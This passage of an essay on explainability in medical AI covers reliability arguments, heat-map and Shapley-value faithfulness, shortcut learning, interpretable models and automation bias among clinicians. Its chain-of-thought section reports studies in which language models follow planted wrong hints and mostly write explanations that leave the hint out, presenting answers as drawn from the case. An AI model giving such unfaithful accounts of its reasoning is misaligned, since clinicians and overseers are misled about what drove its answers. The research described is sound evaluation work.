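Computational reliabilism is less helpful when the indicators conflict. Suppose the eye software does well in validation, but specialists find its results implausible. Durán gives no general rule for which indicator should take priority. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They say that their theory doesn't require it, but later describe it as "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, they say that people resist their theory partly because the practice of demanding transparency is deeply rooted.

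### From many patients to one

Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time. The imaginary breast-screening software, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, easily meets this definition, yet eleven of every twelve women it flags don't have cancer. A radiologist who believed every flag because the software was reliable would nearly always be wrong. She could, however, justifiably believe that a flagged woman has about a one in twelve chance of having cancer.

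Critics object that proven accuracy is a fact about a group, whereas the patient wants to know about herself. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, accept that reliability is a property of a process, not of a single result. They apply this to a doctor and an AI system working together, arguing that the pair's past successes give others some reason to accept its next prediction.

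Proven accuracy across many patients doesn't seem to settle whether a prediction is right for one patient, and an explanation wouldn't settle it either. Even when a doctor can read how a sepsis score is calculated, a risk of 38% only means that about 38 in 100 patients with that score have sepsis. Reading the score does make it easier for her to notice when her patient differs from those patients, for example because a lactate sample was delayed.

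Some philosophers also worry about rare errors so bad that a single one should destroy our confidence in a system. Durán holds that reliable systems sometimes fail, and that a system becomes unreliable only if the failures continue. I think this is too forgiving in some cases. If the eye software labels a blank photograph healthy, the hospital shouldn't wait for a second error, because the software will probably make the same mistake whenever the camera fails.

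A harder problem, known as the reference class problem, is deciding which group of patients to use when judging accuracy. Suppose the eye software gives the right answer for 95% of 900 patients with clear lenses, but only 60% of 100 patients with cataracts. Its accuracy across all 1,000 is 91.5%. A patient with a cataract belongs to both the whole group and the smaller one, so it is unclear which figure shows whether the software is reliable for him.

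The smaller group is the better guide here, but a group can become too small to give a reliable estimate. If the test included only ten patients over 80 with cataracts, and the software was right about eight, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere between 44% and 97%.

Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that good overall results can hide failures in a subgroup, but they don't give a rule for choosing which subgroups to check. A hospital can ask for separate results wherever there is reason to expect a difference, such as for patients with cataracts, which blur the photographs. Judging where to expect a difference takes some understanding of eyes and cameras, but not of the network's weights.

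### From one hospital to another

A system that is reliable in one hospital may fail in another. Blackman and Veerapen quote a paper about a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy that had outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, the lighting was so poor that the system couldn't grade many of the photographs.

Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for cancer care. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local clinicians' conclusions. This shows that Watson's success in the United States (which IBM had exaggerated, according to reports Durán cites) was a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere. It doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, since the local clinicians could have been. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

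This concession to the objection also weakens the comparison with aspirin. An aspirin tablet contains the same chemical wherever it is taken, though patients may respond differently, while the photographs used by the eye software vary with the camera, the lighting and the person taking them.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that explainable systems can also fail in new settings, and that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the training data. But a description of those people would probably not have mentioned the lighting. The safest course is for each hospital to test the software in its own clinics, whether or not it gives explanations.

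### From a belief to a decision

Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a doctor may act on a result just because she is justified in believing it. Suppose a reliable system detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, because waiting could be fatal. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups put safety first, but knowing that the system is accurate isn't enough to decide which risk to take.

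Smart, James and colleagues take a similar view of machine learning in general. They argue that when using a model requires moral justification, its reliability can't provide it, so people have to put robust human processes around the model's outputs as a moral "wrapper".

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) argues that some decisions require explanations. Holm distinguishes two views. The Validation View allows a clinician to use a black box's output if the system has passed the tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. The Explanation View also requires the clinician to have an explanation of why the system gave that output.

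Holm borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can describe the side effects and tell her that the system is very accurate, but can't explain why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Holm thinks this isn't enough for a decision that doctor and patient are supposed to make together, although it may be enough for some other decisions.

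The woman needs reasons before she agrees to this operation, but it isn't obvious that she needs an explanation of the software. She needs to know how likely the cancer is to return after each treatment, what each would do to her life, and how good the evidence is. If studies have covered these questions, her doctor can discuss them without knowing how the network produced its ranking. If not, knowing which entries in her record influenced the ranking is no substitute for the missing studies. Durán and Jongsma similarly say that doctors should be able to explain what the treatments would mean for the patient, rather than explain the algorithm. They also want the system to offer several suitable treatments instead of only the one that seems most effective.

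### Are doctors any easier to explain?

Durán and Jongsma cite John Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the common assumptions that medical AI must be more transparent than we normally require human decision-makers to be, and that people can effectively inspect human decisions. If a radiologist says she called a patient back because a shadow "looked wrong", nobody can check whether that was the real reason.

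Defenders of explainability reply that the comparison is unfair. Freyer and colleagues report several versions of this reply, including that doctors can at least provide some useful information about how they reached a decision. Blackman and Veerapen quote another critic, who points out that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient she considered. If the trials included hardly anyone of the patient's age, she can take that into account.

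Blackman and Veerapen answer that she could do the same with a black box if she knew who was in its training data. They also compare black boxes to clinical guidelines, where about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. This comparison isn't very convincing, because a doctor can read a guideline's reasons and disagree with them.

Holding AI to a different standard can be reasonable even if doctors' reasoning is opaque too. A faulty program can repeat a mistake in hundreds of hospitals, while a doctor's mistaken habit harms only her own patients. Programs are also much easier to test than doctors. A hospital can run one on 10,000 old scans overnight, but it couldn't ask a radiologist to do the same. These are reasons to demand better evidence from AI, but they don't show that a doctor needs an explanation of each result.

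### Explanations for whom?

Several philosophers see options between explaining everything and explaining nothing. Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson hold that what counts as an explanation depends on its purpose, and Holm agrees that the right level of detail depends on what the audience wants to do with it. For example, a developer looking for faults needs to know that asthma lowers the predicted risk, while a nurse deciding whether to take a second photograph only needs to know that the first was too dark.

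This view is sensible, but it could make the term "explanation" so broad that everyone, including London, would be in favour of explanations. For example, a report of how often the software is wrong might count as an explanation because it helps a patient decide whether to have another test.

According to Freyer and colleagues, Theunissen and Browning argue that the hospital, rather than the software, must provide grounds for relying on the system, and that it should audit the system regularly for bias. A patient who asks why she should accept the result would then hear who tested the software, how often the hospital checks it and what happens when it fails. Most patients could make more use of this than of a heat map. But a hospital can have impressive procedures and still miss something like the asthma rule, so somebody involved must be able to find such faults.

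Good procedures and accurate predictions also don't seem to be enough in some cases. Rueda, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue in *“Just” accuracy?* that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. If two patients need the last bed in intensive care, the one who doesn't get it has a claim to know why, and telling her that the system is 92% accurate doesn't give her the reason.

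### How the literature divides

Freyer and colleagues searched for papers published between 2016 and 2024 that took a position on whether the ethical use of AI decision support in healthcare requires explainability. Of the 44 they included, 17 said it does and 27 said there is no general requirement. Ten of the 27 said the need for explainability depends on circumstances such as the level of risk. The other 17 rejected the requirement outright, the same number that accepted it. Only three papers required interpretable models.

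Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers from a six-year period and also found no consensus or trend towards one. In their account, one camp follows London and cares most about proven reliability. The other follows Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice).

Counting the papers on each side overstates the disagreement. Many of the papers that reject a requirement for explainability still call for statistical validation and for transparency about a system's risks and performance. Freyer and colleagues say that examining how each paper uses its terms might reveal more agreement. The counts also can't establish which side is right, and the review left out empirical studies, which might have settled some of the factual disputes.

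Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments so far don't make explanations necessary, as long as a clinician makes the decision. They see a compelling case against letting a black box decide alone, and complain, fairly, that many defenders of explainability confuse the two situations. But their conclusion relies heavily on the clinician, and they cite findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones, even with explanations. If so, explanations and clinician oversight may both be of little help.

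### Which decisions need an explanation?

For many diagnostic tasks, good evidence of accuracy is enough without an explanation. With the eye software, the question is factual, specialists can check the answers, and a hospital can find out how often they are wrong for patients like its own. The same is true of flags on a mammogram. During an emergency call, the dispatcher doesn't have time to study an explanation, so they have to know in advance how far to rely on the alert.

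Risk scores need more caution when past treatment has affected the outcomes in the training data, as it had for the asthmatics. Ordinary accuracy tests can then count a dangerous mistake as a correct prediction. Before a hospital uses such a score to decide who gets treatment, clinicians and developers should be able to examine what the model has learned. If they can't, they should at least train a readable model on the same data and check it for suspicious patterns, which is how researchers found the asthma rule. The treating doctor doesn't necessarily need an explanation for each patient.

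People are owed reasons when an AI system's result helps decide who gets a scarce bed or which of several treatments a patient should have. The reasons for giving someone a bed must include the factors that put one patient ahead of another, so a black box is a poor choice for that decision. A doctor can often give the reasons for a treatment without explaining the software, because they are mostly facts about the options.

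London's argument is hardest to defend for diagnoses that no independent test can confirm, as with many psychiatric disorders. In these cases, "accurate" may only mean that the software agrees with the doctors who labelled its training data. If those doctors made the same mistake, more testing against their labels won't reveal it, so a clinician has good reason to ask which of the patient's symptoms support the diagnosis.

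## Do explanation methods show how a system reached its diagnosis?

Diagnostic software can often give clinicians an explanation for its result. Image software may colour part of the scan, a risk score may come with a list of the findings that raised it, and a chatbot will write out its reasoning if asked. These explanations can look convincing and still be wrong about how the software calculated the result.

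Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies what influenced the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study with breast MRI scans, requires image explanations to mark every region that substantially influenced the output and no others. A doctor can't check this by asking whether the explanation makes medical sense. If a network detected pneumonia from a label in the corner of the X-ray, a heat map that marked the lungs would make more medical sense than one that marked the label, but it would be unfaithful.

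### How a heat map is made

Heat maps of this kind are also called saliency maps. The simplest version shows how much the output would change if each pixel were slightly brighter. For a chest X-ray, the software makes it like this:

1. It runs the network on the X-ray and records *z*, the number that the last formula turns into a probability of pneumonia. Say *z* is 1.000.
2. For each pixel, it calculates how fast *z* would change as the pixel got brighter. If an increase of 0.01 in brightness would raise *z* to 1.002, the pixel's gradient is 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.
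3. It usually ignores minus signs, so that a pixel counts as important whether brightening it would raise or lower *z*.
4. It colours the pixels with the largest gradients red and lays the result over the X-ray.

In symbols, the gradient of pixel *i* is ∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ. The software can compute all the gradients at once by working backwards through the layers, instead of trying the pixels one at a time.

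In a model that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the gradients are the weights. In a deep network, the gradients differ from image to image and describe only the effects of very small changes. If an X-ray shows several clear signs of pneumonia, *z* may barely change when one of them gets slightly fainter, so an important region can have small gradients.

Other methods try to avoid this. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the software fades the image in from a blank one. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels, and produces broad patches of colour. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.

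### Dividing a risk score among findings

Developers often explain risk scores with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In medicine, the players are the patient's findings, and the winnings are the difference between her predicted risk and the risk the model would predict if it were given none of them.

Suppose a model gives a risk of 10% when neither of two findings, A and B, is known, 30% with A alone, 20% with B alone and 60% with both. A adds 20 points if the model gets it first and 40 if it gets it second. The method averages the two orders, so it attributes 30 of the extra 50 points to A.

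| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 (from 10% to 30%) | 30 (from 30% to 60%) |
| B first, then A | 40 (from 20% to 60%) | 10 (from 10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A gets 30 points and B gets 20, which add up to 50, as they always must.

A adds 20 points by itself and B adds 10. The other 20 appear only when the patient has both, and the method splits them equally. If A turned out to be a laboratory error, the risk would fall by 40 points, from 60% to 20%, although a doctor who sees "A: +30" might expect it to fall by 30.

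With more findings, the method averages over every possible order:

credit for a finding = average of (risk with it and all earlier findings − risk with only the earlier findings)

Twenty findings can be present or missing in 1,048,576 combinations, so software usually estimates the average from a sample of them. Most models can't run with a blank entry. SHAP, the best-known tool for this, typically fills the gap with values from other patients, which can produce combinations that no real patient has. Cinà, Röber and colleagues note in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) that someone who wants to hide a model's behaviour can fool SHAP, and they recommend keeping these unrealistic records out of the calculation.

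Even exact Shapley values describe the model, not the disease. For the old pneumonia models, they would have correctly shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but not that this was dangerous.

### Testing the heat maps

Some popular heat maps depend very little on the network they are supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change a lot. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but could only guess on new ones. If a map stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

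Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps looked the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained network. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, though the pattern of positive and negative values had changed. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken a map of a randomised network for a good explanation.

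These tests aren't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. Passing also doesn't prove that a method is faithful, since a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and a separate group marked the same images to show how well people agree. A heat map scored a hit if its hottest pixel fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its hit rate was 29.4% lower than the radiologists' on average, and 65.9% lower for lung lesions. The network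 recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well (AUC 0.969), but the hottest pixel fell on the device only 36% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the maps were unfaithful or the network itself was at fault. If a network recognised chest drains from how patients with drains lie, even a faithful map would miss the drain. Either way, doctors shouldn't rely on the map. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that the team considered heat maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". But Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* mentions practices that already relied on them for quality assurance.

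Newer work tries to separate the two possible faults by changing the image. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer written questions about an X-ray. Heat maps for these models often show "attention", the numbers that set how much each part of the image feeds into the next step of the calculation. The researchers divided each X-ray into 256 squares, covered one square at a time and recorded how much the model's score for its answer fell. If a map is faithful, covering hotter squares should lower the score more, giving a clearly positive correlation between heat and effect.

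None of the correlations was anywhere near what a faithful map would produce. For three versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model, they were between −0.05 and −0.17. For the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL, tested with 64 larger squares, the correlation was −0.12. A radiology model called LLaVA-RAD reached +0.14, but 99.1% of its answers were the same without the image, so there was hardly anything for a map to explain. On another collection of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.05 to 0.06, so the minus signs may mean little.

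Sadanandan and Behzadan compared heat maps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers with radiologists' markings. Both sets of maps matched the markings better than chance, which suggests that the comparison can detect a good map. But better than chance is a low standard, since the hottest point on one classifier's maps fell inside the markings only 37.5% of the time.

Networks are not trained on X-rays with grey squares on them, so covering part of an image may change the output because of the square and not because of the anatomy underneath. For attention-based networks, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recommends switching off the attention to the hidden part instead, and adds that few people in medical imaging do this yet. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried several ways of filling the squares, but none made the correlation positive.

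### Can an explanation justify a single decision?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can't show how a system reached its diagnosis. According to Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, explanations may help people understand how a model behaves in general, but a user often can't tell whether the explanation of a single result is sensible and has to rely on intuition.

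Grote (2023) objects in *The Allure of Simplicity* that heat maps show clinicians where to look but not what to see. If a map highlights the lower part of the right lung and a radiologist sees a cloudy area there, she may assume that the network used the cloudiness. It may instead have used the edge of the diaphragm or the texture of the image. She has to infer the reason herself, and she will probably think of one that she would accept. Boris Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

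Cinà and colleagues reply that the argument applies mostly to images. If an explanation lists glucose and body mass index as the main reasons for a high risk score, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense. If the explanation gives no weight to a test result that worries her, she has a reason to distrust the prediction.

This is a good reply, but it shows that explanations are more useful for rejecting a result than for accepting one. If a score depends mainly on a mistyped glucose level, the doctor should ignore the score. If the score depends on correct and relevant entries, the model may still have weighted them wrongly, and the doctor can't tell that from the list.

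### Finding shortcuts

Explanations have a much better record when developers use them to look for faults. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a common fault called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something unrelated to the disease, such as the patient's position or text on the image, because it happened to appear with the disease in the training data.

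Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while all 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital. The networks could therefore use any feature that distinguished the sources to predict COVID-19.

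The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. To find out why, the researchers made heat maps. The maps sometimes marked the lungs but often marked the letters that label the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, or its edges. The researchers also trained another kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones. This network made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed the letters.

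DeGrave and colleagues then tested these suspicions by altering the images. When they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted with the letters, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

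Testing on the Spanish X-rays revealed a problem before anyone made a heat map, but accuracy tests can miss shortcuts that work in more than one place. The difference in patients' positions was also present in the Spanish images, so part of the performance that remained there may also have been spurious. Similarly, if men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both collections, a network could gain accuracy by recognising men, and testing its accuracy at a new hospital would not reveal the shortcut.

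The maps in this study only had to suggest what to test. A map that is wrong about some patients can still be useful for this, because testing will reveal a bad suggestion. Ghassemi supports this use too. In the 2020 talk described in Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she said explanations should be used to audit systems and find their flaws, while doctors mainly need to know when a system is likely to be wrong.

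However, heat maps will miss shortcuts that have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that were each designed to detect one kind of shortcut. In a widely available COVID-19 collection compiled by computer scientists, sharpness and contrast alone helped to separate positive from negative X-rays. Three collections curated by medical professionals did not have this problem. Sharpness is a property of the whole image, so a heat map has no particular region to highlight. Developers therefore need to examine the data as well as the model.

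### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can follow. A separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, the hospital could use the explanation instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, a doctor doesn't know whether her patient is among the other 10%.

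An explanation can match a system's predictions and still be wrong about how the system made them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and whose workings are secret. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, a simple model fitted to a sepsis score could identify a blood test as important when the score never used it.

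This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a model. A heat map made from gradients doesn't imitate the network, because gradients are exact properties of it. Rudin objects to heat maps because they leave too much out. In one example, the map of the evidence that a photograph showed a Siberian husky looked essentially the same as the map of the evidence that the same photograph showed a flute.

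Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the results of different methods varied by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions far more than changing the method did. Similarly, an interpretable model did about as well as the best opaque one on the pneumonia records.

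Simple, readable models are harder to use for medical images. Grote distinguishes simple models, such as short decision trees, from deep networks with some readable parts, and doubts that simple models can replace deep networks where those perform very well. *MedicalPatchNet* is a deep network with readable parts. It divides a chest X-ray into patches, scores each one separately and combines the scores, which shows how much each patch contributed. Its average AUC was 0.907 for ten findings, against 0.908 for a comparable opaque network. For all fourteen findings, its AUC was 0.902 against 0.911, and its sensitivity was 76.3% against 79.8%. These differences are small, but lower sensitivity means that findings would be missed in more patients. A deep network also still produces the score for each patch, so the doctor can see which patches contributed to the result but not what in them the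 network responded to.

Grote would rather have a model that people understand reasonably well and that works consistently across hospitals than one that performs brilliantly but can fail badly. Simpler models don't necessarily work consistently, though. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a smaller network and a logistic regression that used features from a network, and both did just as badly at new hospitals.

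Another objection is that simple models can give people false confidence. A variable's weight is easy to misread because it depends on the other variables in the formula. If lactate and blood pressure usually worsen together, training may give nearly all the weight to lactate, but the tiny weight for blood pressure won't mean that low blood pressure is harmless. In an experiment that the Schwartz Reisman Institute describes, people were less likely to catch obvious errors when they could see a model's formula. Grote blames information overload for this sort of failure.

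Rudin's case for interpretable models still holds for risk scores built from a modest number of entries. People can misread these scores too, but the model shows everything they need to correct the mistake, whereas someone who misreads a heat map may have no way of finding out. Nobody has yet offered a model for images that is interpretable in the same sense.

### When the system writes out its reasoning

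Language models seem to supply the reasons that heat maps leave out. If a doctor asks a chatbot why it suggested lupus, the reply will list the rash, the joint pain and the low platelet count. Researchers call the text a model generates as it works towards an answer its chain of thought.

To test whether the chain of thought leaves out what really determined the answer, they plant a hint:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
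2. They ask again, adding a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now chooses C, the hint probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. If it argues for C from the symptoms alone, it has left out what made the difference.

A common measure of faithfulness is then:

answers that switched to the hint and mention it / all answers that switched to the hint

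In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this on three leading models from 2025, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The hint explicitly named one option as correct. When the hint was wrong, the researchers counted how often the models' explanations mentioned it.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
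| Correct without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 27% | 17% | 15% |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation mentioned the wrong hint | almost never | 51% | almost never |

The models may have treated the hint as an instruction, which would make the fall in accuracy less surprising. The explanations would still be misleading, because most of them presented the answer as if it followed from the case. Claude was more open than the other models but followed wrong hints about as often. A subtler cue had almost no effect. When the correct answer to every example question was B, the models wrongly chose B on the next question only 1% or 2% of the time.

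Real medical records contain many hints about the diagnosis, such as "probably gout" in a referral letter. If a chatbot adopts the GP's guess and then cites the symptoms to justify it, the specialist will mistake its answer for an independent second opinion. Afolabi and colleagues didn't test referral letters, but they call for studies with less explicit hints.

They also asked each model to list its reasoning steps and quote the part of the question behind each step. Then they deleted the quoted parts one at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer, which they take as a sign that many of the steps did not really affect it.

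This result is weaker than it looks. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and crackling sounds in the lungs would probably still diagnose it if someone deleted the fever, even though she had used it. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one step at a time misses combinations of evidence like this. They also say that deletions improved the models' answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares the rate of improvement among the few questions a model first got wrong with the rate of harm among the many it first got right. Overall, accuracy fell by one to five percentage points.

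The hint test has critics too. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? (2025)* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a doctor might look at a rash again because of a colleague's remark and diagnose lupus from what she sees. If she explains the diagnosis by describing only the rash, her account is incomplete but not false. A model could also mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning, so whether the text mentions the hint is not a reliable sign of whether the explanation is faithful.

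The wording of the hint may also matter. *Lie to Me (2026)* uses six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer the model supposedly gave earlier and an answer key obtained without permission. Its hints are more explicit than those in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, and it warns that this may make models follow and mention them more often. The 51% for Claude therefore describes one model's response to one kind of hint, and a hospital shouldn't assume that its chatbot would mention half of the influences on its diagnoses.

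An incomplete explanation can mislead a doctor as much as a false one if it omits what decided the answer. She can sometimes check for such an omission, without knowing anything about the network, by deleting the GP's guess from the referral letter and asking the chatbot again in a new conversation. Repeating this several times helps because the answers can vary by chance. If the chatbot consistently suggests gout only when the letter mentions it, its agreement with the GP is very little evidence that the GP is right.

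## Do explanations help clinicians know when to follow the AI?

An explanation that misrepresents what the network computed still benefits patients if it helps clinicians follow the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers call this pattern appropriate reliance. They can measure it by giving clinicians both correct and wrong advice, with and without explanations, and counting the correct diagnoses.

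### Why reliance has to be selective

Suppose a clinician is right in 75% of cases and an AI system in 85%, and they make their mistakes independently. In 10,000 cases, the results would be:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| Clinician wrong | 2,125 | 375 |

If the clinician always follows the AI, she gets 85% of cases right. If she could always choose correctly between her own answer and the AI's, she would get about 96% right, missing only the 375 cases that both get wrong.

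The difference comes from the 3,250 cases in which only one of them is right. If she ends up with the correct answer in a share *q* of these, then

accuracy = 63.75% + 32.5% × *q*

If she tossed a coin whenever only one of them was right, she would be correct 80% of the time overall, which is better than working alone but worse than copying the AI. To beat the AI, she has to choose the right answer in more than 65% of these cases, because the AI is right in 65% of them. This gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI were right 97% of the time overall, she would need to choose correctly in about 92% of the cases where only one of them is right.

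A clinician and an AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases, since a blurred scan is hard for both, so the highest accuracy they could reach together is usually below 96%. But the clinician still needs a way to tell who is right when they disagree, and explanations are supposed to provide it.

### How much do doctors gain from accurate AI?

In 2023 the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported that giving radiologists an AI system's predictions for chest X-rays did not improve their accuracy on average, although giving them the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the predictions as an independent second opinion, even though these were partly based on the same information they had seen.

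Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found something similar with GPT-4. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. This difference could easily be due to chance. Yet *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

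Later trials found larger benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2025 trial, also led by Goh, in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than physicians without it, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion. However, doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

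A dermatology experiment shows where the potential gains go. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations and could change their mind. The last two rows of this table follow from the counts in the paper:

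| | Correct answers out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctors after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| Following CORA every time | 644 | 87.5% |
| Picking whichever was right | 692 | 94.0% |

The doctors improved a lot, but they would have done better by copying CORA. In 219 of the 736 answers, either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both. The doctors ended up with the correct answer in 64% of these, while copying CORA would have given them 78%.

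The doctors didn't follow CORA blindly. They adopted its correct advice 64% of the time when they had been wrong, and resisted its wrong advice 65% of the time when they had been right. These rates are similar, but CORA was right in nearly four out of five of these disagreements, so the doctors should have deferred to it more often unless they could tell when it was wrong. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which was far from the best model available in 2026.

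### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Automation bias can mean following a wrong suggestion or missing what the software fails to flag. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured the first kind. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a grade for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

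| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These alarming figures overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions account for part of the gap. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so we don't know how accurate they would have been without one. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right by themselves, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and correct suggestions raised it by the other 20.

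Experience gives some protection against AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers called 7 of 30 scans unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. But in the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists got just under half of their grades right, so a hospital can't assume that its senior staff are immune.

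Reported rates of automation bias vary widely, partly because researchers calculate them from different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgment in only 29.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports harm from adopting wrong AI output in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so its mistakes misled pathologists about one time in ten. The 0.2% figure describes the risk to patients from this system, but the one-in-ten rate is a better guide to how well pathologists resisted bad advice and what might happen with a worse system.

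Language models mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases.

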